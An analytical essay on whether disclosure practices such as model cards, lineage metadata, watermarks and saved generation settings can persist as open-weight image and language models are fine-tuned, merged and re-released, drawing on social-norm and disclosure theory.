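# Whether open-weight model ecosystems can sustain voluntary disclosure norms

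## Open-weight models, their modified versions and what is disclosed about them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. People often modify these models and release the results, which others modify in turn. In most places, they don't have to disclose where their model came from, what went into its training, or whether the images it generates carry an identifying mark. Many disclose this anyway, out of habit or courtesy, or because their software does it automatically. It is unclear whether these practices can last, because anyone can copy a model without copying the disclosures.

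### What a download allows

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and a model can have from hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of them. To draw a picture or write a sentence, a program loads the weights and runs the user's request through a long series of multiplications. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers sees every request and can refuse some, mark every output and withdraw the model. It gives all of this up if it publishes the weights. Anyone who downloads them has a private copy that they can alter and run offline in any compatible software, and the publisher cannot recall it.

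*The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, an essay from the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, argues that weights without data and code do not let people properly study or modify a system, so the first developer's decisions become everyone else's defaults. That seems too strong for modification, given how many people modify models with little more than the weights. The argument holds up better for study, because nobody can read from a weights file which photographs were used in training or who agreed to that use, and for most facts of this kind the developer's word is the only source.

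### How people make derivative models

A derivative model is one that someone made from another model and released. The simplest method is fine-tuning, in which someone continues training a finished model on new data, usually far less than the original developer used, and saves a complete new set of weights.

An adapter leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small file of corrections. The usual type is the LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026) explains as part of a study on screening adapters for child sexual abuse material. A model stores its weights in large tables. For a table W, training produces two thin tables, B and A, and the adapted model uses W + BA in place of W, so the adapter works only with its base model. The width of the thin tables, called the rank, is small; 16 was the most common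 value in the study's sample of adapters. If W has 1,024 rows and columns, a rank-16 adapter needs 32,768 numbers, while a full fine-tune would adjust 1,048,576. An adapter therefore takes up only a few megabytes and costs little to train.

A merge combines models that share the same layout, for instance by averaging their corresponding weights. A merge can also add an adapter's changes permanently to its base model's weights. Either way, the result is one ordinary weights file that doesn't show which part came from where. A quantized copy is the same model with each weight rounded, say from 16 bits to 4. It needs about a quarter of the memory and fits on a home computer, but usually loses some quality. In distillation, the developer trains a second model to imitate the first one's outputs. Unlike a merge or a quantized copy, the second model may have a different size and layout and use none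 of the first model's weights, so its file need not contain any trace of the first model.

A derivation step links a parent model to a model made from it, and a lineage is the whole chain or network of these steps. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) draws lineages as family trees. IBM's language model Granite 3.1 had 146 descendants over five generations. Five of its eighteen direct children were fine-tunes and thirteen were quantized copies. Image models have lineages too. Realistic Vision v5.1, an enthusiast's fine-tune of Stable Diffusion 1.5 for photorealistic portraits, is the base for all the adapters in *Adapters as Data* (2026), which draws on a public set of 64,974 of them. Each adapter reproduces one person's face and is two derivation steps from Stable Diffusion.

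### Hugging Face and Civitai

Hugging Face is the main general-purpose hosting platform. Each model has a repository, a folder with its own version history that holds the weights and a descriptive page. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* lists over 3 million models, 1 million datasets and 2 million small apps. *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Hugging Face, 2026) reported 13 million users. They include Google, Meta, Alibaba and nearly a third of the Fortune 500, as well as many people with no company affiliation. Companies' share of downloads fell from around 70% before 2022 to roughly 37% in 2025, while unaffiliated developers' share rose from 17% to 39%.

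*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) describes how many of the newer publishers quantize, fine-tune and repackage other people's models instead of building their own from scratch. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, those published by lmstudio-community, an account that mostly reposts language models in quantized form, had the most downloads, with 16.4% of the total. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek came second with 9.6%. Many people therefore first encounter a laboratory's model on a page that the laboratory did not write.

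Civitai dates from 2022 and specializes in image generation, though it has since added video and music. CTPwiki's *CivitAI* likens it to DeviantArt, a site for artists' portfolios, and Hugging Face to GitHub, a site for programmers. Many of Civitai's users are enthusiasts and amateurs. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) reports that the site had about 3 million registered users and 12 to 13 million monthly visitors in November 2024, and that the same people make both the images and the tools for making them. Members posted 4,847 paid requests between October 2023 and January 2025, mostly for adapters and similar tools.

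*Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) gives the most recent full count of Civitai's models. In January 2025 the site had 9,948 checkpoints, which are complete models that can generate images on their own, and 221,304 adapters and other add-ons, plus 40.6 million images. Members can also train adapters on the site. *Customization under Fire* (2026) cites a case study by the cloud company Runpod that puts the number trained at 868,069 a month. If that figure is even roughly right, most of these adapters are never made public, since all the models on display in January 2025 amounted to only about a quarter of that monthly number.

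In April 2026 Civitai moved its mature content to a second site, civitai.red, largely because of pressure from payment processors, according to TechTactician's *6 Sites Like Civitai*. A model can appear on both sites, and Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026) show that since November its creator can give it a different title, description and cover on each. Users of the two sites may therefore see different descriptions of the same file.

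### Five carriers of disclosure

The fullest disclosures are usually in the model card, a document published with the model that describes its origin, data, uses and limits for people deciding whether to use it. The same folder normally contains a licence or use policy, which lists what the developer permits and forbids. These documents can easily be lost when someone uploads a modified version, because it gets a new page that lacks the original model's card unless the uploader copies or links it.

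Metadata fields are short entries in a fixed format, such as the licence, the language and the parent model. The uploader fills them in, and programs such as the platform's search filters read them. Laufer and colleagues could draw their trees because a Hugging Face tag can name a model's parent. An uploader can break that link simply by leaving the field empty or choosing a wrong value. On Civitai, the equivalents include descriptive tags and the trigger word, which a user types to switch on an adapter's effect. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) notes that platforms' moderation relies heavily on this uploader-supplied material.

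It may be possible to learn some of what an adapter does without relying on the uploader's description. Africa and colleagues trained 957 harmless adapters on seven kinds of subject, such as faces, birds and textures, then tried to identify each adapter's subject from its weights alone. Their classifier scored 0.976 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. This method helps identify what an adapter draws, but it would not reveal whose photographs the hobbyist used, or with what permission.

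Software usually writes the text stored inside image and adapter files, without anyone deciding to disclose anything. Many image tools save the generation settings in the picture file: the prompt, the model's name, and the seed, a number that fixes the random starting point. Other hobbyists use these settings to reproduce a look, and Civitai uses them to list the models behind a picture. Training programs write a similar header into adapter files. Africa and colleagues found that one popular program records the training in detail, including the learning rate and how often each trigger word appeared, while another records little more than the base model, a step count and a single trigger word. How much a hobbyist discloses can therefore depend on software they chose for other reasons.

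Files often also carry provenance data, a machine-readable history of where the content came from and how people changed it. Taking a screenshot removes all such text, and converting the file to another format often does too. Software can also miss text that is still in the file. Until early November 2026, Civitai missed settings that some PNG images stored in compressed form.

A watermark is a signal in the content itself, usually an invisible pattern across the pixels. The developer adds it either with a few lines of code that run after the model generates an image or by training the model to produce marked images. Only someone with the matching detector can read it. Anyone who runs the weights in another program avoids the added code, but removing a trained-in watermark requires retraining or replacing part of the model. People can also attack the watermark in a finished image by distorting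 the image or having another model redraw it.

A visible label is a caption or badge saying that AI made the picture. It is the only form of disclosure meant for ordinary viewers, and the only one they can read without using a tool or visiting another page. The app or the person posting the picture adds the label. Cropping the picture or reposting it without the caption removes it.

### A model, an adapter, a merge and an app

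Suppose a laboratory releases an image model, Kestrel, on Hugging Face. The model card describes the training pictures and the model's known faults. In its use policy, the laboratory forbids pictures of real people without their consent and asks anyone who publishes Kestrel's output to say that AI made it. The laboratory's own program for running Kestrel adds an invisible watermark as its last step.

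A hobbyist trains an adapter for Kestrel on sixty scans of linocut prints and uploads it to Civitai with some sample pictures and a trigger word. Another user averages Kestrel with someone else's portrait fine-tune of it, adds the linocut adapter at 70% strength, and uploads the blend as one complete model, Inkwell. A small company then runs Inkwell on its own server for a greeting-card app, where customers type a birthday message and pay for a picture.

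| Disclosure | Where the adapter could lose it | Where the merge could lose it | Where the app could lose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card and use policy | The hobbyist writes a new page and links to neither | Inkwell's page describes the style and skips the parents | Customers never see a model page |
| Fields for parent and licence | The hobbyist leaves the licence blank | Inkwell's maker names Kestrel and omits the fine-tune and the adapter | The company publishes no model, so it fills in no fields |
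| Text inside files | The training program writes only a short header | The merging program saves a new file without the adapter's header | The server exports pictures without their settings |
| Watermark | The hobbyist draws the samples in another program, which adds none | Inkwell's users run it in that program too | The company never installs the laboratory's watermarking step |
| Visible label | The sample pictures have no caption | Inkwell's sample pictures have none either | The company adds no label, or a customer crops it off |

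In this example, disclosures can be lost even if nobody lies and hardly anybody deletes anything, because each person makes a new version of the model and the earlier disclosures stay with the old version. One loss can also lead to another. If the hobbyist's page doesn't link to the use policy, a later user who starts from that page may never learn that the policy exists, and the greeting-card company could sell portraits of real people in good faith.

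Whether the watermark survives modification depends partly on the laboratory. If the laboratory had trained the watermark into the component of Kestrel that turns the model's internal representation of an image into pixels, a linocut adapter that didn't change that component would probably have preserved the watermark. Inkwell's maker could still have removed it unknowingly, for example by replacing the component to get sharper colours.

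Some companies build products on open image models. Character.ai, an entertainment app where people chat with fictional characters, announced in its blog post *Post-training image models for fandom* (2026) that the models behind its comics and in-app pictures are further-trained versions of the open model Qwen-Image. Most users tap once and the app writes the prompt from their chat, so they get a picture without dealing with a model card or a setting. Character.ai named the parent model anyway, and the greeting-card company could do the same. If it didn't, its customers would have little chance of finding out from the picture.

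## What a disclosure norm is and why it might not last

Character.ai may have named Qwen-Image in its blog post because its staff think companies owe credit to the developers of the models they use, because other companies name theirs, because a lawyer read the licence, or because someone in marketing thought engineers would be interested. The post would look the same in every case, but the reason affects how long the practice lasts. A company following its lawyer's advice won't stop just because its competitors do, but one that was copying them probably will.

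### Bicchieri's definition of a social norm

In *The Rules We Live By* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines a social norm by what people believe and prefer, not only by what they visibly do. For example, "name the base model when you upload an adapter" is a social norm among people who upload to Civitai if enough of them know that the rule applies to uploading an adapter and prefer to follow it on two conditions. They must believe that enough other uploaders follow it and that enough others expect them to follow it. Bicchieri calls these beliefs empirical and normative expectations, respectively. Some people comply only if they also think that others might reward or punish them.

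A norm can exist while nobody acts on it, because people prefer to follow it only if they believe enough others do. Every uploader might be willing to name the base model if the others did, and still not name it because they each believe the others don't. Uploaders also differ in how many others must disclose before they will, and they decide based on how many they believe do, which may be wrong.

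Bicchieri reserves the term "social norm" for situations in which people's interests conflict but they could all gain by cooperating. Suppose two adapter makers build on each other's work. If both write proper notes, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one does, the writer gets 0 and the other gets 4. If neither does, each gets 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma: writing nothing gives a higher payoff whatever the other person does, so neither writes notes. Bicchieri argues that a norm changes what the players want. Someone who expects the other to write notes, and accepts that the other may fairly expect the same, now ranks both writing first, neither writing second, and being the only one to write last. The new game has two stable outcomes: both write notes, or neither does. A community that has stopped disclosing could therefore stay that way even if all its members would prefer to start again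 together.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) sets out a rival account by Brennan, Eriksson, Goodin and Southwood. On their view, a norm exists when a significant proportion of a group personally holds attitudes that support a principle, and a significant proportion knows this. If all uploaders privately thought model cards were pointless, they could not have a norm of writing them. On Bicchieri's account they could, since each uploader might wrongly believe that the others care. Her account seems more useful for asking whether disclosure will last, because it identifies the beliefs whose loss would end the practice.

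### Habits, conventions, defaults, licences and laws

A simple way to tell a norm from a habit is to ask whether people would carry on if everyone else stopped. Bicchieri notes that people in Pittsburgh wear coats in winter and would do so whatever their neighbours wore. A hobbyist who records training settings to reuse them next month has a similar habit. It doesn't depend on what other people disclose, but it covers only what the hobbyist finds useful.

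Following a convention is in each person's own interest as long as others follow it too. Bicchieri's example is the hand signals of traders on a stock exchange floor. Nobody scolds a trader who invents a private signal, but the trader can't make a trade with it. Likewise, a programmer who saves generation settings in a layout that no other program can read has mostly wasted the effort. Such conventions can settle how people disclose something, but not whether they disclose it.

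With a software default, the tool's maintainers decide once for everybody, and users may never learn that there was a decision. A licence term is a formal condition that a rights holder can try to enforce, while the state enforces laws. Bicchieri distinguishes norms from legal rules by their penalties. The penalties for breaking a norm are informal, ranging from gossip to ostracism, and there may be none. These categories overlap in practice. If a laboratory's licence requires credit but the laboratory never enforces that term, the people who still give credit may be following a norm that the licence started.

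Automatic disclosure is harder to classify. An image tool may write the settings into every picture without asking. A user who doesn't know this isn't following a norm, because she is unaware of any rule. The tool's maintainers might still be following one, if they keep the feature because other maintainers do and because hobbyists expect it. A norm can also develop among users once most of them know about the saved settings, because anyone who removes the settings before posting has then made a choice that others can resent.

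A training program might instead fill in a model card that the uploader publishes unread. This is also a default, but it can mislead visitors about the norm. Bicchieri points out that people often judge whether others follow a norm by its visible consequences, and are mistaken when those consequences have another cause. In a community that disapproves of premarital sex, for example, people may credit the norm for a low number of teenage pregnancies when the real cause is contraception. Similarly, someone who browses thousands of tidy model cards could wrongly conclude that uploaders care about documentation. The mistake might even help, because people are more likely to write a card if they believe others do.

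If a platform refuses uploads without a model card, the presence of a card isn't evidence of a norm. What the uploader adds beyond the required minimum is better evidence. Uploaders can also avoid the requirement by using another site. Bicchieri cites Turnbull's 1972 study of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who repaired leaking roofs at night so that nobody could offer help and expect a favour in return. The Ik recognized their norm of reciprocity but avoided situations where it would apply. An uploader who picks a site with no card requirement may still agree that people should document their models.

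### Four measures of whether a norm lasts

Counting cards and tags is easier than finding out what uploaders expect of one another. Four counts are worth keeping apart:

- Coverage is the share of released models, or images, that carry the disclosure at all.
- Completeness is the share of the expected items that the disclosure fills in.
- Retention is the share of derivative models that still carry a disclosure published with the model they descend from.
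- Accuracy is the share of the statements that are true of the model they now accompany.

Suppose 200 derivative models all have parents with full cards, and a full card has four items: base model, training data, licence and known faults. If 150 of the 200 have a card, coverage is 75%. If those cards contain two of the four items on average, completeness is 50%. If 60 of the 200 models come with a copy of the parent's card or a link to it, retention is 30%. If 240 of the 300 statements on the cards are true, accuracy is 80%.

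These figures can move in opposite directions. If the platform generated a one-item card for each of the 50 models without one, coverage would rise to 100% and completeness would fall to about 44%. An uploader who copies the parent's whole card improves retention but may reduce accuracy, for example if the page for a quantized copy lists test scores that only the original achieved. It also matters whether a count treats all models equally or weights them by downloads, since a few popular undocumented models could affect more people than thousands that nobody uses.

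For practical purposes, a norm is lasting if these measures hold up as newcomers replace existing members. But the measures can't show that a norm causes the behavior. Krupka and Weber measured norms more directly in experiments described by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. They asked people how socially appropriate various actions were and rewarded them for matching the most common answer. This gave participants a reason to report what they thought the group believed rather than what they believed themselves. Asking uploaders in the same way how appropriate it is to omit a base-model tag would help distinguish a norm from a convenient default.

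### The argument for decay

The argument that disclosure norms can't last among people who share open-weight models has four premises:

1. Disclosure costs the person who makes it and mostly helps other people.
2. Anyone who has the weights can release them again without the disclosure.
3. Other people rarely notice an omission, and they punish it even more rarely.
4. Each re-release requires a fresh decision to disclose.

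If all this is true, disclosure should become less common with each generation of models. Suppose that everyone who makes a derivative model passes on the parent's disclosure with probability *r*. After *n* derivation steps, the expected share of models that still carry it is *r*ⁿ, so small differences in diligence compound over a long lineage. After five steps, the depth of Granite 3.1's family tree, the share is 33% if *r* is 0.8 and 77% if *r* is 0.95.

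This calculation assumes that nobody ever restores a lost disclosure. Let *a* be the probability that someone restores it when the parent lacks it. If *s* is the share of one generation that carries the disclosure, the share in the next is *rs* + *a*(1 − *s*). When *r* is 0.8 and *a* is 0.1, the share falls to 80%, then 66%, then about 56%, and eventually levels off at a third. Some facts are easier to restore than others. An experienced hobbyist may recognize an adapter's base model and fill in the missing tag, but can recover the list of training photographs only by tracing the lineage back to a page where the developer published it. The parent's name is therefore more useful than most other entries on a card, since people can use it to find the rest.

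### The uploader's choice as an inequality

The values of *r* and *a* depend on choices that individual people make. An uploader who weighs only personal costs and benefits will disclose if

*B* + *q*(*G* + *L*) > *C*

Here *B* is her private benefit, such as having notes for later. The cost, *C*, includes the time disclosure takes and any harm from revealing the information, such as giving rivals a recipe or admitting that she used photographs without permission. *G* is the credit she gets from people who notice a disclosure, and *L* is the trouble she gets from people who notice an omission. The probability that anyone notices is *q*, which for simplicity is the same in both cases.

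Suppose someone uploading a model would need 40 minutes to write a full card, which would save her 10 minutes later. She values the credit for writing one as much as 20 minutes of her time and would give up 60 minutes to avoid a public complaint. If the chance that anyone notices is one in ten, her expected benefit is 10 + 0.1 × (20 + 60) = 18 minutes, so she uploads the model without a card. She would write one if the chance rose to four in ten, which would raise the benefit to 42 minutes, or if a program cut the work to 15 minutes.

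The inequality does not explain why people often keep to a norm when they are completely anonymous and almost certain to get away with breaking it. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists this among the objections to early theories of norms, which explained compliance in much the same way, as a means of avoiding penalties and earning approval. Bicchieri's explanation is that people learn to cooperate in small groups and carry that behaviour into new settings as a rule of thumb, until it becomes clear that they lose too much by doing so.

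To fit her definition of a norm, the left side needs another term, *N*(*x*), for the weight the uploader gives to expectations she considers fair. This term matters only while the uploader believes that a large enough share, *x*, of other uploaders also disclose. A conscientious uploader might therefore write the 40-minute card without expecting thanks, but stop writing cards after noticing that nobody else writes them.

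### When silence counts against a model

Economists have a well-known argument that disclosure can be in a seller's interest even when nobody demands it. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, imagines a salesman who knows several facts about a product and may conceal any of them but can't lie. The buyer knows this and decides how much to buy. Milgrom proves that the salesman reveals everything relevant, because the buyer assumes the worst about anything left out. Sanford Grossman had made essentially the same argument a year earlier, as Milgrom acknowledges.

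To see why, suppose there are five image models of quality 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and only the makers know which is which. If no maker discloses anything, users expect the average, 3. The makers of the two best models therefore publish their results to show that their models are better than average. Users now know that the undisclosed models are the bottom three, with an average of 2, so the maker of the 3 has a reason to publish. The remaining two average 1.5, so the maker of the 2 publishes as well. Users can then work out that the only model without published results is the worst one. Economists call this process unravelling.

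Unravelling depends on several assumptions that often don't hold for people who share open-weight models. If it did work for model cards, it would be a strong reply to the claim that disclosure mostly helps people other than the discloser.

The process runs to completion only if disclosure is free or nearly free. If publishing costs each maker 0.75 in the same units, it stops early. The maker of the model worth 2 would net 1.25 by publishing, less than the 1.5 it would get by staying silent alongside the maker of the model worth 1.

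Users also need to be sure that the maker knows the facts. *Certification Design with Common Values* credits Dye with showing in 1985 that sellers of poor goods can hide among sellers who don't know the quality of what they sell. Suppose there are two models at each quality level from 1 to 5, and only one maker in each pair knows the quality. The five uninformed makers are silent, and their models average 3. The informed makers of the 1 and the 2 can stay silent too, because the seven silent models then average about 2.6, which is higher than the quality of either of their models. This seems a serious problem for merges, whose makers may not know what data went into the parent models. A blank training-data entry may mean that the maker has something to hide or was never told.

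Milgrom also assumes that the salesman can't lie, perhaps because a demonstration would expose him or because the law forbids false advertising. A demonstration can show whether a model draws hands well, but not whether the photographers gave permission. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the salesman's statements are still true, but the buyer can take in only a limited number of facts, and in one stable outcome the salesman reports only the most favourable ones. This version may be closest to a real model page, where a visitor looks at six sample pictures and skips the section on limitations.

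Buyers may also be less suspicious than the theory requires. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory game between senders with private information and receivers who had to act on what they were told. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence when they got no repeated feedback. Senders predicted receivers' actions accurately on average, which suggests that they withheld bad news because they expected it to work. Users of image models get quick feedback on picture quality but almost none on where the training data came from.

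Sellers often stay silent, and *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) treats this failure of unravelling as one of the three main theoretical issues it reviews. Open models add another difficulty, because unravelling works only if the person choosing the model cares about the missing fact. Someone who wants linocut birthday cards has reason to avoid an adapter with no sample pictures, but may not mind that the page doesn't say whose linocuts the hobbyist scanned. The printmaker minds, but has no say in which adapter that person downloads. Unravelling probably encourages disclosure of base models, memory requirements and picture quality, but does little to encourage disclosure of facts that matter mainly to outsiders.

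### Reputation and the chance that anyone notices

An uploader who doesn't need downloads may still want a good reputation. The Stanford Encyclopedia summarizes a model by Bénabou and Tirole in which people contribute to a public good for the material payoff, for the satisfaction of giving, and for the good opinion of observers, who judge contributors' character by what they contribute. The last motive requires that observers can connect the contribution to a person. A laboratory that plans to release models for years has a reputation to protect, as does a hobbyist with a following, but someone who uploads a single merge from a throwaway account does not.

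Bicchieri distinguishes three reasons for complying with a norm: fear of punishment, a wish to please, and acceptance that other people's expectations are reasonable. She argues that anonymity weakens the first two, so a norm among strangers survives only if a critical number of them accept it as reasonable. This condition is demanding but not impossible to meet. Hobbyists who have struggled to reproduce someone's undocumented picture may accept that it is reasonable to expect people to save their settings.

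Punishment also has a free-rider problem. The person who complains about a missing credit spends time and risks an argument, while everyone who relies on credits benefits. The political scientist Robert Axelrod suggested a further norm of punishing those who fail to punish, but somebody has to enforce that norm too. In an experiment by Reuben and Riedl, which the Stanford Encyclopedia also reports, group members decided how much to contribute to a common good. Every group drifted towards free-riding when members couldn't punish each other, but many groups settled on a contribution rule and kept to it when they could. So if the claim that people rarely punish omissions is true, it is a serious problem for disclosure norms, and their survival depends heavily on whether communities can meet something like Elinor Ostrom's conditions for self-governance.

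Omissions are also hard to punish because they are ambiguous. Bicchieri and Chavez studied a version of this problem with a game in which one player proposed how to split $10 and the other could accept or refuse. The proposer could choose an equal split, keep $8 and offer $2, or let a coin flip decide between the two. Most participants believed that a majority considered both the equal split and the coin flip fair. Proposers chose the coin most often when the other player would know that they had done so. When the other player knew the coin was an option but couldn't tell whether it had produced the result, proposers most often chose to take the $8. Similarly, when an uploader leaves the training data blank, nobody can tell whether they are reluctant to disclose it or don't know what it was.

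However, a norm may also survive longer because people miss omissions. Bicchieri suggests that norms about private behaviour may outlast others because nobody sees how many people break them, and may then decay very quickly once that number becomes public. If uploaders overestimate how carefully others document their models, they have more reason to be careful themselves. An audit that accurately reported that most model cards were empty might therefore make documentation worse.

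### Defaults

Each re-release requires a fresh decision to disclose only if disclosure takes effort and omission takes none. A merging program can reverse this by copying the parents' names into the new file, so that hiding them takes effort. *C* in the inequality then falls to almost nothing, and even a slight private benefit or a faint concern for reputation is enough to motivate disclosure.

Bicchieri's account of norms gives some further support. She thinks that people in a familiar kind of situation often do what they usually do, without weighing the downsides. An uploader who sees a box for the base model probably just fills it in. On this view, uploaders make a fresh decision about whether to disclose less often than the argument for decay suggests, at least while the upload page looks familiar.

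Defaults might also make a missing disclosure more informative. When every popular tool records the base model, users have more reason to suspect that someone removed the record from a file that lacks one. This restores part of the unravelling argument. It works less well for pictures, because screenshots and format conversions also remove the recorded settings, so users can't easily tell when someone has removed them on purpose.

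A program also can't record information it has no access to. It can copy a file name or a learning rate, but it can't find out whether an illustrator agreed to the use of her drawings. A default also doesn't reduce the part of *C* that comes from the information itself, so someone who regards a prompt as a trade secret will look for the switch that turns the record off. And since anyone can fork an open-source tool and change its defaults, disclosure that depends on a default depends on the few people who maintain the popular versions.

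### How many defections a norm can survive

Nobody can prevent people from re-releasing a model without its disclosures, but norms can survive some violations. Bicchieri expects some cheating whenever a norm conflicts with self-interest, and whether each person complies depends on whether they believe enough others still do. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of an honest community. It can shun a single cheat, but if a large group of thieves moves in, people stop expecting honesty and eventually see no reason to be honest themselves.

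*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) offers a way to work out when this happens. A person's threshold is the number of others who must do something before that person will do it too. At that number the benefits begin to exceed the costs, so in the disclosure inequality the threshold is the lowest *x* at which the left side is larger than the right. Granovetter's example is a riot, but the same arithmetic applies to uploaders.

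Suppose 100 uploaders each name their base model only once a certain number of others have done so, and that these thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The uploader with threshold 0 discloses regardless of what anyone else does. That is enough for the uploader with threshold 1, those two are enough for the uploader with threshold 2, and the practice spreads until all 100 disclose. If the uploader with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, only the first uploader would disclose, because everyone else would need at least two others to go first. A small change in one person's threshold can therefore reduce the number who disclose from 100 to one.

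In general, if *F*(*x*) is the share of people with thresholds at or below *x*, and a share *r*(*t*) has joined by time *t*, then *r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*)). The process settles at a share *r* where *F*(*r*) = *r*. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, state the condition for everyone to join using numbers of people instead of shares. For every whole number *L* from 0 to one less than the size of the group, more than *L* people must have a threshold of *L* or lower. The altered group fails this condition at *L* = 1, because only one person has a threshold of 1 or lower.

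Granovetter's basic model does not let people drop out again, but it is easy to run in reverse. All 100 of the original uploaders start out disclosing, and each continues only while the number of others disclosing is at least their threshold. Disclosure falls furthest if the most committed uploader, whose threshold is 0, leaves the site. The uploader with threshold 99 then sees only 98 others disclosing and stops. The one with threshold 98 sees 97 others and stops too, and so on until nobody is left. If the person who leaves has a threshold of 50, the decline stops with 50 people still disclosing. If the person who leaves has a threshold of 99, nobody else stops.

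Real communities are unlikely to have such neatly spaced thresholds. Suppose instead that 30 of the 100 will disclose no matter what, and that the other 70 will do so only while at least 60 others do. Everyone discloses at first. If 39 of the 70 stop for reasons of their own, each of the remaining 61 people still sees 60 others disclosing, and the norm holds. If one more stops, each sees only 59, so the rest of the 70 stop too, leaving only the 30 committed members. The practice won't recover even if the original reason for stopping disappears, because those who stopped need to see 60 others disclosing and now see only 30. A count of model cards taken just before the collapse would have shown 61% coverage, but not how close the norm was to failing.

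These examples assume that people act exactly when their threshold is met. Macy and Evtushenko instead let the threshold affect only how likely each person was to act, and allowed people to stop after they had started. A small amount of randomness made the outcome more predictable because it became less sensitive to gaps in the distribution of thresholds. Someone occasionally acts before their threshold is met, which can bridge a gap or even start the practice in a group with no one at threshold 0. These effects were stronger in larger groups. Random lapses can also spread, but Macy and Evtushenko expect them to be reversed quickly if the average threshold is fairly low. A platform with millions of members therefore seems less likely than a group of 100 to lose a norm because one person left.

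But uploaders don't see the whole platform. Macy and Evtushenko point out that people respond to what their own connections do, so a practice can stall in one part of a network even when the overall numbers would support it. Someone who makes portrait adapters may look mainly at other portrait adapters, and if few of those name their training data, a high disclosure rate elsewhere on the site won't make much difference.

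## Generation settings saved in images and adapter files

Saved generation settings probably depend less on what other people do than any other disclosure people attach to open image models and their output. The software writes them automatically, and the person who made the image is often the first to need them again.

### What the tools write

Two free programs set most of the pattern for saving generation settings in images. Stable Diffusion web UI, which a developer known as AUTOMATIC1111 released in 2022, has a form with boxes and sliders. ComfyUI, from 2023, has a diagram in which the user connects nodes that each do one job, such as loading a model or reading a prompt. Both run on the user's own computer and store text in every PNG file they save unless the user turns this off. The PNG format has room for labelled text alongside the pixels, and ordinary image viewers don't display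 this text.

The web UI writes a single block. For a picture made with Inkwell, the merged model in the greeting-card example, plus an adapter for gold ink, it would look something like this:

```
a lighthouse in a storm, linocut print <lora:goldink:0.6>
Negative prompt: text, blurry, people
Steps: 28, Sampler: DPM++ 2M, Schedule type: Karras, CFG scale: 6.5,
Seed: 1830442917, Size: 768x512, Model hash: 3f9a1c07be, Model: inkwell,
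Lora hashes: "goldink: 81c4e0d2a95b", Version: v1.10.1
```

The first line is the prompt, with a tag that applies the adapter at 60% strength. The negative prompt lists what the picture should avoid. The seed fixes the random noise the program starts from, and the sampler is the method it uses to refine that noise in 28 steps. The CFG scale sets how closely the program follows the prompt. The hashes are short codes computed from the model files. They still identify a file after someone renames it, but usually not after someone changes its weights.

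Another user can open the picture in the web UI, read the block and copy its values into the form with one click. If she has the same model and adapter, she should get nearly the same picture, and can then change one word of the prompt to see its effect. ComfyUI saves the whole diagram, so dragging a picture into its window rebuilds every node and connection. This record is fuller but harder for other software to interpret. Seeds also don't transfer well between the two programs, which by default generate their starting noise differently.

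Even an intact block is incomplete. This one lists Inkwell but none of the models used to make it, and it wouldn't show that the user later repainted the sky in a photo editor.

When someone uploads a picture to Civitai, the site looks for this text, displays the settings beside the picture and links to the models it recognizes. Wagner and Cetinic reproduce part of the record that Civitai supplies to outside programs for one picture from November 2024. It contains the prompt, for a polka-dotted squirrel, and identifies the model by Civitai's version number. According to changelogs collected by Releasebot, visitors can copy all of a picture's generation data at once, and since September 2026 the site has also read settings from videos made in ComfyUI. Until a fix in October 2026, Civitai could credit a re-upload instead of the official model when both pages carried the same file.

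### Why makers keep the settings

Saving generation settings in an image or adapter file takes its maker almost no effort, and the settings let her return to a good result months later even if nobody else ever reads them. This makes saved settings the best counterexample to the premise that disclosure burdens the discloser and mostly helps others.

Other people also have reasons to want these settings saved. Beginners learn by loading a stranger's settings and changing them. Model makers benefit because every picture that names their model is a free advertisement with a link. On Civitai they can also earn tips when members generate pictures with their models, so an accurate record of which model made each picture is worth some money to them.

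Some people put in extra work to disclose. ComfyDeploy's *How ComfyUI-ImageMetadataExtension works in ComfyUI?* describes an add-on that saves ComfyUI's settings in a form Civitai can read. The add-on is a fork of an earlier one, so its programmer used the freedom to copy and change things to make disclosure easier, whereas the argument for decay treats that freedom as a way to lose disclosures. On Civitai's feedback board, WaffleBroZ complained in *Cross Tagging Resources on External Generations* that they couldn't credit all the models behind some pictures, because the site wouldn't accept adapters from one model family on a picture made with a model from another. In November 2026 Civitai added a way to mix families when listing a picture's models. One complaint is weak evidence of a norm, but this user was asking to disclose more than the site allowed.

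However, the private benefit gives makers a reason to save the settings but not to publish them. A maker could keep the original file, post a copy without the settings, and still be able to reproduce the picture. If most makers don't do this, the main reason may be that removing the settings takes an extra step.

### How many pictures carry settings

*Civiverse* (De Rosa Palmini, Wagner and Cetinic, 2024) collects records of 6,546,165 pictures posted to Civitai between October 2023 and April 2024. The records have fields for the seed, size, steps, sampler, CFG scale, prompts, model and adapters. The paper doesn't report how many pictures had these fields filled in, but it reports 6.1 million unique prompts. Each unique prompt comes from at least one picture, so at least 93% of the pictures appear to have had a prompt.

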